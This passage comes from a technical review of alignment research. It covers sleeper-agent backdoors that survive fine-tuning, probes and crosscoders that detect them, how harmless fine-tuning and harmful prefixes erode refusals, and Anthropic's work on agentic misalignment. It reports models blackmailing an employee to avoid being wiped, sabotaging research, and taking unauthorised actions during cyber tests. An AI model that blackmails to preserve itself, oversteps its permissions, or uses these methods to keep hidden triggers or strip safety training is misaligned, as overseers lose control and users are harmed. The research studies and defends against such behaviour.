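| Llama 8B | Yes | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Survived | Survived |

Fine-tuning on normal answers did not remove the behaviour in four of the five models, which supports the original finding. But the general requests came from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, so the experiment tests helpful demonstrations more than harmless ones.

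The other findings held up less well. Distilled reasoning made the behaviour easier to remove rather than harder, and the behaviour was hardest to remove from an 8B model. The researchers consider their evidence on size weak, and the models had also been trained on different amounts of data to plant the behaviour. SFT on normal answers removed the planted behaviour from three sleeper agents trained by other people, with little damage to their abilities. In the 70B models, pirate training removed the behaviour in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate.

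The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the new way of speaking spreads to triggered prompts and displaces the planted response. This fits the example above. A chat model already answers general requests well, so training on normal answers changes its weights little. Talking like a pirate is unfamiliar, so training on it produces large updates to weights that all prompts share. *Backdoor4Good* (2026) similarly found that planted conditional behaviours often survived instruction tuning but could weaken after fine-tuning on code, which was less like the data used to plant them.

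### Suppressed or removed

When the Llama researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the planted behaviour came back, so pirate training had overridden the rule without deleting it. In some runs with normal answers, the behaviour disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, which the researchers couldn't explain or predict. A triggered rate of zero at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the rule has gone. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests whether suppressed behaviour returns by training the corrected model further on either the original bad data or unrelated reasoning data.

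Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted harmful rules in Qwen3-8B agents, which act by calling software tools. They then fine-tuned the agents on a second rule with a different trigger. Across 115 experiments, the second fine-tuning erased the original behaviour about 56 percent of the time. In the other cases, that behaviour survived at least partly, or the old trigger began to set off the new rule's action. Training the agents to behave well when they saw the second trigger then removed almost all the surviving behaviour.

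Even so, when Huang and colleagues translated one corrected model's activations into the words those activations favoured, words linked to the original trigger still appeared in the middle layers. They take this as a sign that the model still recognised the trigger after it had stopped acting on it, much as a chat model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it. The evidence is thin, because similar words had also appeared for a non-trigger input before the correction. The words could be a general leftover of the planting rather than a sign of recognition.

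### Reading the two modes from activations

A planted rule that survives safety training might show up in the model's activations even when its outputs look normal. Anthropic tested this on its sleeper agents in April 2024. The researchers' probe was the difference between a model's middle-layer activations when the question "Are you a helpful AI?" was answered "no" and when it was answered "yes". They calculated it without examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

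This probe reached an AUROC of 99.3 percent on a model planted with the insecure-code rule. That is how often it correctly ranks a pair of prompts in which one will set off the bad behaviour and the other won't. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on the other sleeper agents. On Claude 2 without the planted behaviour, it did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

The controls weaken the case that the probes read the model's intentions. Probes built from questions with plain factual answers did almost as well, reaching up to 98.7 percent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. Anthropic traced this to how strongly the model represented the two modes. In the middle layers, coding prompts varied most by whether the trigger was present, so many different directions could detect it. The same direction barely separated prompts that weren't about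 code, so the model was representing whether it was about to write insecure code, not just the year in the prompt.

Anthropic warned that planting the behaviour may have made this signal so prominent. A model that developed a hidden goal during ordinary training might represent it much less clearly. Hubinger similarly said on AXRP that the planted models probably started out by following an instruction to deceive, so their internals may differ from those of a model that arrived at deception on its own.

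### Traces of narrow training

The strongest support for that warning comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data, including false facts, bad advice and a game of hiding a word. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text, then averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

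These averages showed what the training was about. For a Gemma model trained on false facts about baking, the words most strongly associated with the difference included "Culinary". When the researchers added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

An investigating agent based on GPT-5 received the activation results and identified the general aim of the training for 91 percent of the models, using at most five queries to them. An agent without the activation results identified it for only 39 percent, even with 50 queries.

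Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, and the training set has no other text on which this would raise the loss. When they replaced the part of the activation along this difference with the original model's value, the fine-tuned models predicted their own training data less well. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting ordinary text, as the explanation implies.

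Mixing ordinary text into the training data supplies the missing penalty. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 narrow ones weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify more than the general topic. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model, which may partly explain the weaker traces. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

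Success at reading a narrowly trained model is therefore poor evidence that the same tool would work on a normal assistant. It is less clear how far this applies to sleeper agents, because none of the 33 models had behaviour that depended on a trigger, and sleeper agents also learn from normal responses, which should reduce any constant bias. The four models in which Haselhorst and colleagues planted behaviour were trained on 90 percent ordinary data and still stood out on triggering prompts. Mixing in ordinary data can therefore hide the subject of the training when the model processes unrelated text, without hiding what the model does when the trigger appears.

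Later work has tried to make models with planted behaviour more realistic. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking how natural such a model's activations look before using it as a test case. It also cites a finding by Szablewski and colleagues that interpretability results on these models depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe.

### Finding features that cause the behaviour

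A readable trace of a behaviour may not cause that behaviour, so *Delta-Crosscoder* looks for features that change what a narrowly trained model does. Crosscoders are usually biased towards features shared by the original and fine-tuned models. To counter this, the paper adds a loss for predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and lets only non-shared features contribute to the prediction.

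The researchers tested the method on ten narrowly trained chat models. In all ten, adding or subtracting at least one of the three highest-ranked features influenced the trained behaviour. The best earlier crosscoder variant succeeded in six. To check for false discoveries, the researchers also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every non-shared feature scored between 0.49 and 0.51, meaning the two copies shared it almost equally, and none had a systematic effect.

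Many of these features also worked in the original chat model, before the narrow training. Adding one made the model agree that professional bakers recommend 450°F, a false claim it rejected without the feature. In models trained on bad advice, one feature controlled harmful answers and another refusals, and both had similar effects in the original model. Its later layers could evidently already turn these directions into behaviour, although that doesn't show that the original model ever used them this way. The effects were weakest for a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Steering it had little effect on unrelated prompts and more effect when the researchers asked about its favourite animal.

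All ten models show the effects of their training without a trigger, so they are easier cases than a sleeper agent. If a planted rule is inactive on all the text used for the comparison, the two models' activations may hardly differ, which would leave few differences for the crosscoder to detect. Auditors would need text that contains the trigger or something close to it. Correcting the behaviour directly with SFT would require the same kind of text.

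## How later fine-tuning weakens safety training

Refusals often weaken when a developer fine-tunes a chat model on ordinary tasks, even though the data contains no harmful requests. A planted rule, by contrast, can survive training that never triggers it.

### Ordinary data, fewer refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had both been through SFT and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They trained each model for one pass on Alpaca or Dolly, two public sets of ordinary instructions and answers. They also connected the Llama model to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, which has questions about pictures. Before and after training, GPT-4 scored the models' responses to 330 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 was the most harmful. The table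 shows the percentage of responses that scored 5.

| Harmless training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: before | GPT-3.5 Turbo: after | Llama 2 7B Chat: before | Llama 2 7B Chat: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | – | 0 | 18.8 |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage to safety worse. Adding 250 safety demonstrations to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent, but adding 1,000 did no better. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful demonstrations removes refusals far more completely and takes far fewer examples.

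The choice of harmless examples also affects how much fine-tuning weakens safety training, according to earlier work reviewed in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several competing explanations for the weakening. For example, safety behaviour may depend on a small set of weights, or fine-tuning may move the model back towards its pretrained behaviour because pretraining influenced it much more than safety training did. The best-known explanation concerns the first few words of a response.

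### A refusal that depends on its opening

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a response begins. Llama 2 7B Chat opened 96 percent of its responses to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Base models rarely start a refusal, but they can evidently continue one. When the researchers made the Llama 2 base model start with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 69 to 2 percent. The same opening lowered the Gemma 7B base model's rate from 85 to 1 percent.

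The researchers also measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model at every token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later, similar to the early-token gap in Gemma 2. They think ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to change its predictions for later tokens. People don't write demonstrations that start a harmful answer and then refuse, and reinforcement learning scores the model's own responses, which almost never start harmfully once it has learned to refuse.

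Suppose a model answers a harmful request by opening with either "Sure" or "I cannot", and always completes a refusal once it has written "I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers is then the probability of "Sure" times the probability of continuing harmfully after "Sure":

| Invented model | Opens with "Sure" | Continues harmfully after "Sure" | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
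| After safety training that changes only the opening | 1% | 95% | About 1% |
| The same model after harmless fine-tuning | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| A model also trained to stop after "Sure", after the same fine-tuning | 40% | 5% | 2% |

The second model looks almost perfectly safe when a test lets it choose how its answer begins. Llama 2 7B Chat behaved somewhat like this. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to answer harmfully 42 percent of the time, and when they supplied 40 tokens, it did so 57 percent of the time.

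Harmless data can shift how a chat model opens its responses, because the model often begins ordinary answers with a stock phrase, such as an offer to help, while many task datasets go straight to the answer. If the model gives the first word of a database query in the training data a probability of 0.001, the loss on that word is 6.9, ten times the loss on a word with a probability of 0.5. This high loss causes large updates, which Qi and colleagues suggest also disturb the openings of refusals.

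Most of the damage occurred in the first ten training steps. When Llama 2 7B Chat was fine-tuned on database queries, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 13.6 percent in ten steps and was only 14.9 percent after more than 600. When the model was fine-tuned on summaries of chat conversations, the rate reached 22.1 percent after ten steps and 25.5 percent by the end.

### Gentler training, and practice at recovering

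If the first few steps do most of the damage, smaller steps at the start should prevent it. Qi and colleagues tested this with warm-up, a routine setting that raises the learning rate gradually, over the first ten steps. The final rate of harmful answers fell from 23.4 to 3.8 percent after training on chat summaries and from 15.4 to 3.3 percent after training on database queries, with no effect on performance in either task. Even without warm-up, harmless fine-tuning doesn't always do much damage. Training on school mathematics raised Llama's rate only to 3.3 percent, and the chat version of Gemma 7B never exceeded 2.9 percent on any of the three datasets. Gemma's learning rate was a quarter of Llama's, which may explain some of the difference.

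The researchers also designed a training objective that protects the first five tokens. It multiplies the usual SFT update for each token by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the model before fine-tuning and a larger $\beta_t$ gives stronger protection. Once a token has become four times as probable as it was originally, its updates shrink to about 12 percent of their normal size if $\beta_t$ is 2, but only to 93 percent if it is 0.1. The researchers used 2 for the second to fifth tokens and 0.1 after that.

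At the first training step the two models are identical, so $w_t$ is 1 and the objective offers no protection. Without the warm-up, the objective failed on chat summaries, where the rate still reached 23.1 percent. With the warm-up, the rate fell to 3.2 percent on both datasets, barely lower than with the warm-up alone. For harmless data, these results support the importance of early training steps more strongly than that of early tokens.

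The proposed remedy for shallow safety training is to teach the model to recover from a bad start. Qi and colleagues took 256 harmful requests $x$, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and minimised

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}).$$

The model is given the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and trained to refuse from there. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is between 1 and 100. The training data also includes harmless instructions with the model's own answers, to keep it helpful.

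After this extra SFT, Llama 2 7B Chat continued a harmful answer 2.8 percent of the time when given its first five tokens, and 4.5 percent when given 40. Its score on a helpfulness test fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. It also stayed safer after later fine-tuning on harmless data. Without any warm-up, it gave harmful answers 2.1 percent of the time after fine-tuning on chat summaries and 3.8 percent after fine-tuning on database queries. Some of this benefit may come from the additional ordinary refusals, since the comparison was with the unmodified chat model. Varying the openings of refusals, as in the OLMo 2 experiments, addresses a related weakness but doesn't teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer.

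Preference training can also suppress unsafe tokens further into a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, on average across three models, a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

### Whether the safety representations survive

A model that has stopped refusing may no longer recognise harm, or may recognise it without acting on it. Models can show signs of recognising harm even while writing a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through responses, and examined the activations there. The further into a response the marker came, the more clearly its activations separated harmful from harmless content. Activations at the response's ordinary tokens gave a much weaker signal.

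In *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the original model's safety directions still work after harmless fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three chat models for five passes over 50,000 Alpaca examples. To find the safety directions, they subtracted the original models' average activations on unsafe responses from those on safe ones, using the attention components that best distinguished the two. Adding these directions to the fine-tuned models cut the rate of harmful answers from 54 percent to under 1 percent in Llama 3 8B, from 31 to 5 percent in Llama 3 70B, and from 49 to 5 percent in Mistral Large 2.

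The 8B model still answered 98.1 percent of ordinary Alpaca requests, down from 99.4 percent before the intervention. The researchers added the same directions for every prompt, so the model itself must still have distinguished harmful requests from ordinary ones. They didn't report whether it could also distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied models whose safety had been weakened by training on long chains of thought. They suspected that the new reasoning habits were masking the models' safety behaviour, and tried to remove those habits by deleting weights. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the input it receives. They then deleted the weights that scored in the top 40 percent on reasoning problems but not in the top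 30 percent on a safety dataset. The models gave clearly fewer harmful answers afterwards, while deleting a random 20 percent of weights made no difference.

This supports masking, but the test favoured that result. The researchers protected the weights most important for the safety data and chose the two percentages using the reduced models' safety scores on JailbreakBench, one of the benchmarks they reported. A damaged model can also score as safe because it writes nothing useful.

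To restore safety without losing the reasoning, they used the reduced model as a guide. They trained small LoRA adapters so that the full model's activations on harmful prompts matched the reduced model's activations on the same prompts with a reminder to avoid harm. A second objective kept its activations on reasoning problems unchanged. The training used no written refusals. The table gives percentages before and after this repair:

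| Model | Built on a safety-trained chat model | Harmful answers on JailbreakBench | School mathematics solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker 7B | Yes | 43 → 0 | 93 → 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No | 45 → 1 | 92 → 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | No | 33 → 0 | 88 → 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | No | 23 → 0 | 94 → 94 |

For comparison, SFT on 50,000 safe chains of thought lowered OpenThinker's rate only to 9 percent and reduced its mathematics score to 79. The repair also cut harmful answers from 66 to 6 percent in a medical model and from 47 to 3 percent in a financial one. Refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose by at most 2 percentage points in the models tested.

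Li and colleagues conclude that further training hides safety mechanisms without removing them. But the three DeepSeek models recovered as fully as OpenThinker, even though they didn't start from safety-trained models. The method may therefore recover a recognition of harm that came from pretraining, and not the remains of earlier safety training. Some base models refuse some harmful requests, which also supports this explanation. When OpenThinker "lost" its alignment, it probably stopped connecting this recognition to a refusal. Its complete recovery, however, can't show how much of the original safety training survived.

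*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that routes harmful requests to refusals. This would explain why safety is easy to lose and easy to restore.

### Detecting harmful training from the weights

If a model still recognizes harm after fine-tuning, its activations may look reassuring even though it no longer refuses. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead compare the weights of a fine-tuned checkpoint with those of the trusted model it started from. Their method doesn't require running either model.

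They first made reference copies of four chat models by training them on harmful answers, refusals or ordinary tasks. Averaging the weight changes gave one typical harmful change, $\mu_C$, and one typical non-harmful change, $\mu_N$, which combined the refusal and ordinary-task runs equally. They then described a new checkpoint's weight change as a mixture of the two:

$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C + \gamma_N}.$$

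A change made of 0.3 times the harmful pattern and 0.9 times the non-harmful one scores 0.25. Across 760 checkpoints, the scores rose with the harmful share of the data, with a rank correlation of about 0.99 in each model family. However, a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the data was harmful.

The score reflected what the model had learned to do as well as the subject of the prompts. When two checkpoints were trained on the same harmful requests, one with harmful answers and the other with refusals, the one trained on harmful answers scored higher in nearly every comparison. The method separated harmful from harmless checkpoints almost perfectly when 5 percent of the data was harmful (AUROC 0.995), but much less reliably at 1 percent (AUROC 0.718).

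The method is poorly suited to catching accidental weakening, because it counts ordinary fine-tuning as non-harmful. A model that became less likely to refuse harmful requests while learning to summarise chats could get a low score. Scores correlated with how often attacks succeeded, but the correlation was much weaker once Bao and colleagues accounted for the type and length of training, and in Mistral it became slightly negative. The method also failed on models with a planted trigger, with an AUROC of 0.232, where guessing would give 0.5. Adding 24 reference checkpoints with the same kind of trigger raised this to 0.721, but an auditor would have to know what kind of trigger to look for.

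### Why refusals weaken while planted rules persist

Ordinary fine-tuning data lacks harmful requests, just as the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* lacked the trigger. Yet ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals, while the planted behaviour mostly survived safety training. Because both kinds of training lacked the relevant examples, their absence can't explain the different results. A more likely explanation is that the two differ in how strongly they change the weights that all prompts share.

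The sleeper agents already behaved well on the prompts in their safety training, so the training had little to correct. In the earlier numerical example, the shared term moved by only 0.0025 times the step size. The correction is much larger when a chat model opens almost every answer with a stock phrase and the new data never uses one. If the phrase's first word has a probability of 0.98, the first update lowers its score by 0.98 times the step size. Refusals begin at the same position, after the same template markers, so the resulting changes in shared weights can also affect them.

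The results from the Llama sleeper agents fit this explanation, since training on unfamiliar pirate-style answers removed the planted behaviour more often than training on normal answers.

Harmful requests also resemble the fine-tuning prompts more than a trigger does. "How do I break into a network?" has the same form as thousands of ordinary how-to questions, so training a model to answer those can also change how it responds to this one. The model can keep a separate response for a special tag that never appears in the data, because no fine-tuning prompt resembles it.

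Safety training looks more fragile than planted behaviour partly because the two are judged by different standards. Llama 2 7B Chat counts as weakened after fine-tuning on Alpaca, although about 84 percent of its responses to harmful requests still avoided the most harmful score, while planted behaviour counts as persistent even though some training recipes remove it. Both safe responses and planted behaviour can return with little further training, which suggests that fine-tuning often overrides a response without erasing what produced it.

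Recovery examples strengthen refusals by adding a situation that was missing from the training data, in which a harmful answer is already under way. Developers can write these examples because they know what a harmful answer looks like, but they can't write them for a planted rule until they have some idea of what triggers it.

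## Claude: demonstrations, reasons and documents

After training Claude 4 in 2025, Anthropic concluded that its safety data had covered conversations but very little of the work a model does on its own as an agent. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to fill that gap, including demonstrations of good conduct, demonstrations that also explain the conduct, and documents about what kind of AI Claude should be.

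### Dilemmas for an agent

The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma and give it a chance to do something harmful. In the best-known test, the model controls a company email account. It reads that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In other tests, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic calls such behaviour agentic misalignment. It reported in 2025 that models from every major developer tested showed some willingness to act this way, though it knew of no real cases. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints this description.

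Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's behaviour. Its safety training might have rewarded such actions by accident, its other training might have generalised badly, or its safety training might have left a gap. They favour the last explanation because nearly all of Claude 4's helpful and harmless data consisted of chats without software tools. They also saw misalignment fall during reinforcement learning, which is hard to explain if that training was causing the problem.

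They think that in a situation safety training doesn't cover, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continuing it as an AI in such a story might. When they gave the AI in the research sabotage test a name other than Claude, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often. This fits the character account, on which assistant training refines one character among many. But the rate of misbehavior was still high under the name Claude, so a weaker link to that character can't be the whole explanation.

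An experiment with reinforcement learning supports the idea of a gap. The researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to harmful chat requests, leaving the requests unchanged. The tools were useless for the requests, but including these versions in training made the model improve somewhat faster on the agentic tests.

### Adding reasons to the demonstrations

The SFT experiments started from Sonnet 4, a finished chat model, so they measure what further SFT adds to a model that has already had reinforcement learning. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas much like the tests. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The rate of misaligned actions fell only from 22 to 15 percent.

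To get better responses, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt while generating them and removed it before training, as Meta had done with Llama 2. The most effective instruction told the model to think about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. In one resulting transcript, the assistant refuses to alter performance data, explains that this would falsify records, and plans to raise its complaint through proper channels. Without the instruction, the assistant also behaved well but put less effort into its ethical obligations.

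| Further SFT on Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good conduct with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The assistant acts well in both sets, so its actions can't explain the difference between them. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasons, because the instruction also asked for transparency and deference to humans. The better responses therefore express particular values as well as explaining them. A cleaner test would keep the values fixed and vary only whether the response explains them. "Reasoning" here means the explanation in the visible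 response, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking step.

Another instruction, which told the model to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, worked in the opposite way. When the researchers placed it before well-behaved responses during training, misaligned actions became rarer than when they trained on the same responses without it. The character account can explain this too, because behaving well despite orders to be ruthless is stronger evidence of good character.

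### Advice about someone else's dilemma

Training on copies of a test can improve the test result without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic saw this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it trained on test-like dilemmas. That model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such data.

The researchers therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much freedom to give automated defences, because attackers are moving faster than staff can authorise a response. Claude declines to choose a number. It asks what caused an earlier automated outage, suggests automating only steps that are easy to reverse, and says that the operations and leadership teams should decide.

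Training on three million tokens of such advice worked as well on the agentic tests as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment, where training on the dilemmas had not helped.

The advice data differs from the tests more in form than in purpose. To produce it, the researchers gave Claude a summary of the failure they were worried about, a model taking extreme action to advance its interests. They also gave it Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave. Claude listed relevant principles and invented scenarios to test each one. It then drafted prompts and revised them to sound more like real users. The first response to each prompt was written under an instruction to follow the constitution. Finally,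 a new instance of Claude read the exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit the constitution better.

The final rewrite mattered most. Without it, the rate of misaligned actions was 19 percent, barely below Sonnet 4's original 22 percent. Leaving out the revision of the prompts raised the rate only from about 1 to 2 percent, which could be chance. The final rewrite resembles the revisions in Constitutional AI, where simply telling a model to improve its response also produced most of the improvement. But a rewrite can change both what the advice recommends and how well it explains why, so the result shows that the quality of responses matters but not which aspect of quality made the difference.

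Anthropic was evaluating its own methods. It designed the training, the tests and the broader assessment, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Sonnet 4 because its weights aren't public. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's score of zero on the agentic tests doesn't guarantee its safety in other situations, and later events support their caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses four incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity testing. Anthropic had deliberately removed the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, but it still attributed the incidents partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which is much the same thing the blackmail test was built to detect.

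### Teaching through documents and stories

If a model relies on what it learned in pretraining where its safety training has gaps, adding to the pretraining material might help. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with synthetic document training. They continued training a base model on text that Claude had written to resemble ordinary pretraining data, then ran SFT on a small, general set of chat transcripts.

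To get variety, Claude first listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand subtypes. It then wrote documents of each subtype, which other instances rewrote and scored. The documents discuss the constitution or show AIs acting in line with it, and some are neutral or critical. Claude was instructed not to invent facts about the wider world.

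The researchers also added about 12,000 short stories about AIs that behave well. None was written to target blackmail, and many describe only an ordinary difficult conversation. The narration explains the AI character's decisions and shows it setting boundaries or handling self-criticism. Adding the stories reduced misaligned actions by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with the other documents alone. In the best result, the documents and stories together lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. These figures aren't comparable with those for Sonnet 4, because they come from a different test and a model without Sonnet 4's full safety training.

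Documents also taught the contents of the constitution better than chat examples did. The researchers turned each document into a conversation by having Claude write a question that the document's text could answer. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it than those trained on the conversations. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values.

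Kutasov and colleagues suggest, without claiming to have established it, that a model learns facts mainly from documents and learns how to use them from chats. A chat example that contains an unfamiliar claim might teach the model that claim, but it might also teach the model that the assistant invents answers to such questions.

The models that recalled the constitution better also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less often, which suggests they had learned more than how to recite it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This gap persisted after SFT on high-quality responses, and even in Opus 4.5. Some of what the documents taught may therefore have remained knowledge about a character called Claude, without fully shaping how the model answers as itself.

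### Identical demonstrations, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed more directly how documents can change what a model learns from SFT. A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave. The work came from an Anthropic fellowship programme, and three of the five researchers were Anthropic staff, but they used open models and published their code and data.

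Researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The reason was a taste for affordable things in one spec and a fondness for American culture in the other. They trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about one of the specs, then gave both copies the same SFT on cheese preferences. The copy trained on the affordability spec went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

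Bayes' rule shows why the documents could matter so much. If $A$ is the affordability explanation, $B$ the American one and $D$ the cheese data, then

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}.$$

Both explanations predict the same choices of cheese, so the last fraction is 1 however many examples there are. The demonstrations can't distinguish between the explanations, and the one the documents favoured remains more probable. But the documents have to present the behaviour explicitly as a consequence of the value. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports a further test in which it wasn't enough for the two to appear in the same data.

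Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment. They wrote a spec that draws partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to explain why fear of being shut down can distort judgment. Training on documents about this spec, combined with SFT on simple conversations, cut the average rate of misaligned actions from 68 to 5 percent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 percent in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, SFT on conversations that included written reasoning left the rates at 48 and 14 percent. The documents alone also reduced the rates much less than the combination did.

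The advantage shrank as the amount of SFT grew. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero with or without the documents, so the test can't show any difference beyond that point.

Another experiment compared specs that contained the same five rules, presented alone, with detailed subrules, or with explanations of the values behind them. With the rules alone, the model sometimes used them to excuse misaligned actions, for example by reasoning that its own deletion would be irreversible and therefore break a rule against irreversible actions. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reasoning appeared in 20 percent of cases with the rules alone, 12 percent with subrules, and 2 percent with explanations. Both the subrules and the explanations lowered the overall rate of misaligned actions.

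### How easily later training overrides the documents

The cheese demonstrations never contradict either spec, but real training data is rarely so consistent. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, added a few contradictions. They invented a port where an AI assigns trading crews to voyages, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained the base model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter, then on general instructions, and finally on 8,192 demonstrations in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the two later differed, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

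The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. Bayes' rule makes this less surprising, since in the example of the professional and the saboteur, two insecure answers were enough to overturn odds of 99 to 1.

The model could still recall the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. Recall of the charter and conduct in line with it rose together in Anthropic's experiments, but later demonstrations that conflict with the charter can apparently worsen conduct without reducing recall.

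Rules that the demonstrations never covered were also hard to teach. When the demonstrations covered only five of the charter's seven clauses, documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26 to 37 percent in Gemma 3 27B. Some documents contained worked examples of the two clauses, and replacing them with descriptions made the gains smaller. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in an artificial setting, and Baines and colleagues say that AI companies may have better methods.

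The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a small Claude model for harmlessness, three of which had already been trained on constitutional documents. Those three stayed ahead of the fourth throughout. The test favoured the documents, however, because the rewards encouraged the same behaviour as the documents.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported much less persistence. The researchers trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that choose well in fictional scenarios, and another on the same amount about AIs that choose badly. They then applied SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. The copies still differed on multiple-choice questions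 similar to the documents. On agentic tests, their average scores didn't differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained on neither set.

On the chat tests, both copies did at least as well as the model without documents. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about misbehaviour, however the story ends, may make the subject more prominent to the model. This complicates Anthropic's explanation of its first story experiment, which compared stories about well-behaved AIs only with having no stories. The studies used different documents and rewarded different things in later training, so they don't directly contradict each other.

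### Looking for the change inside the model

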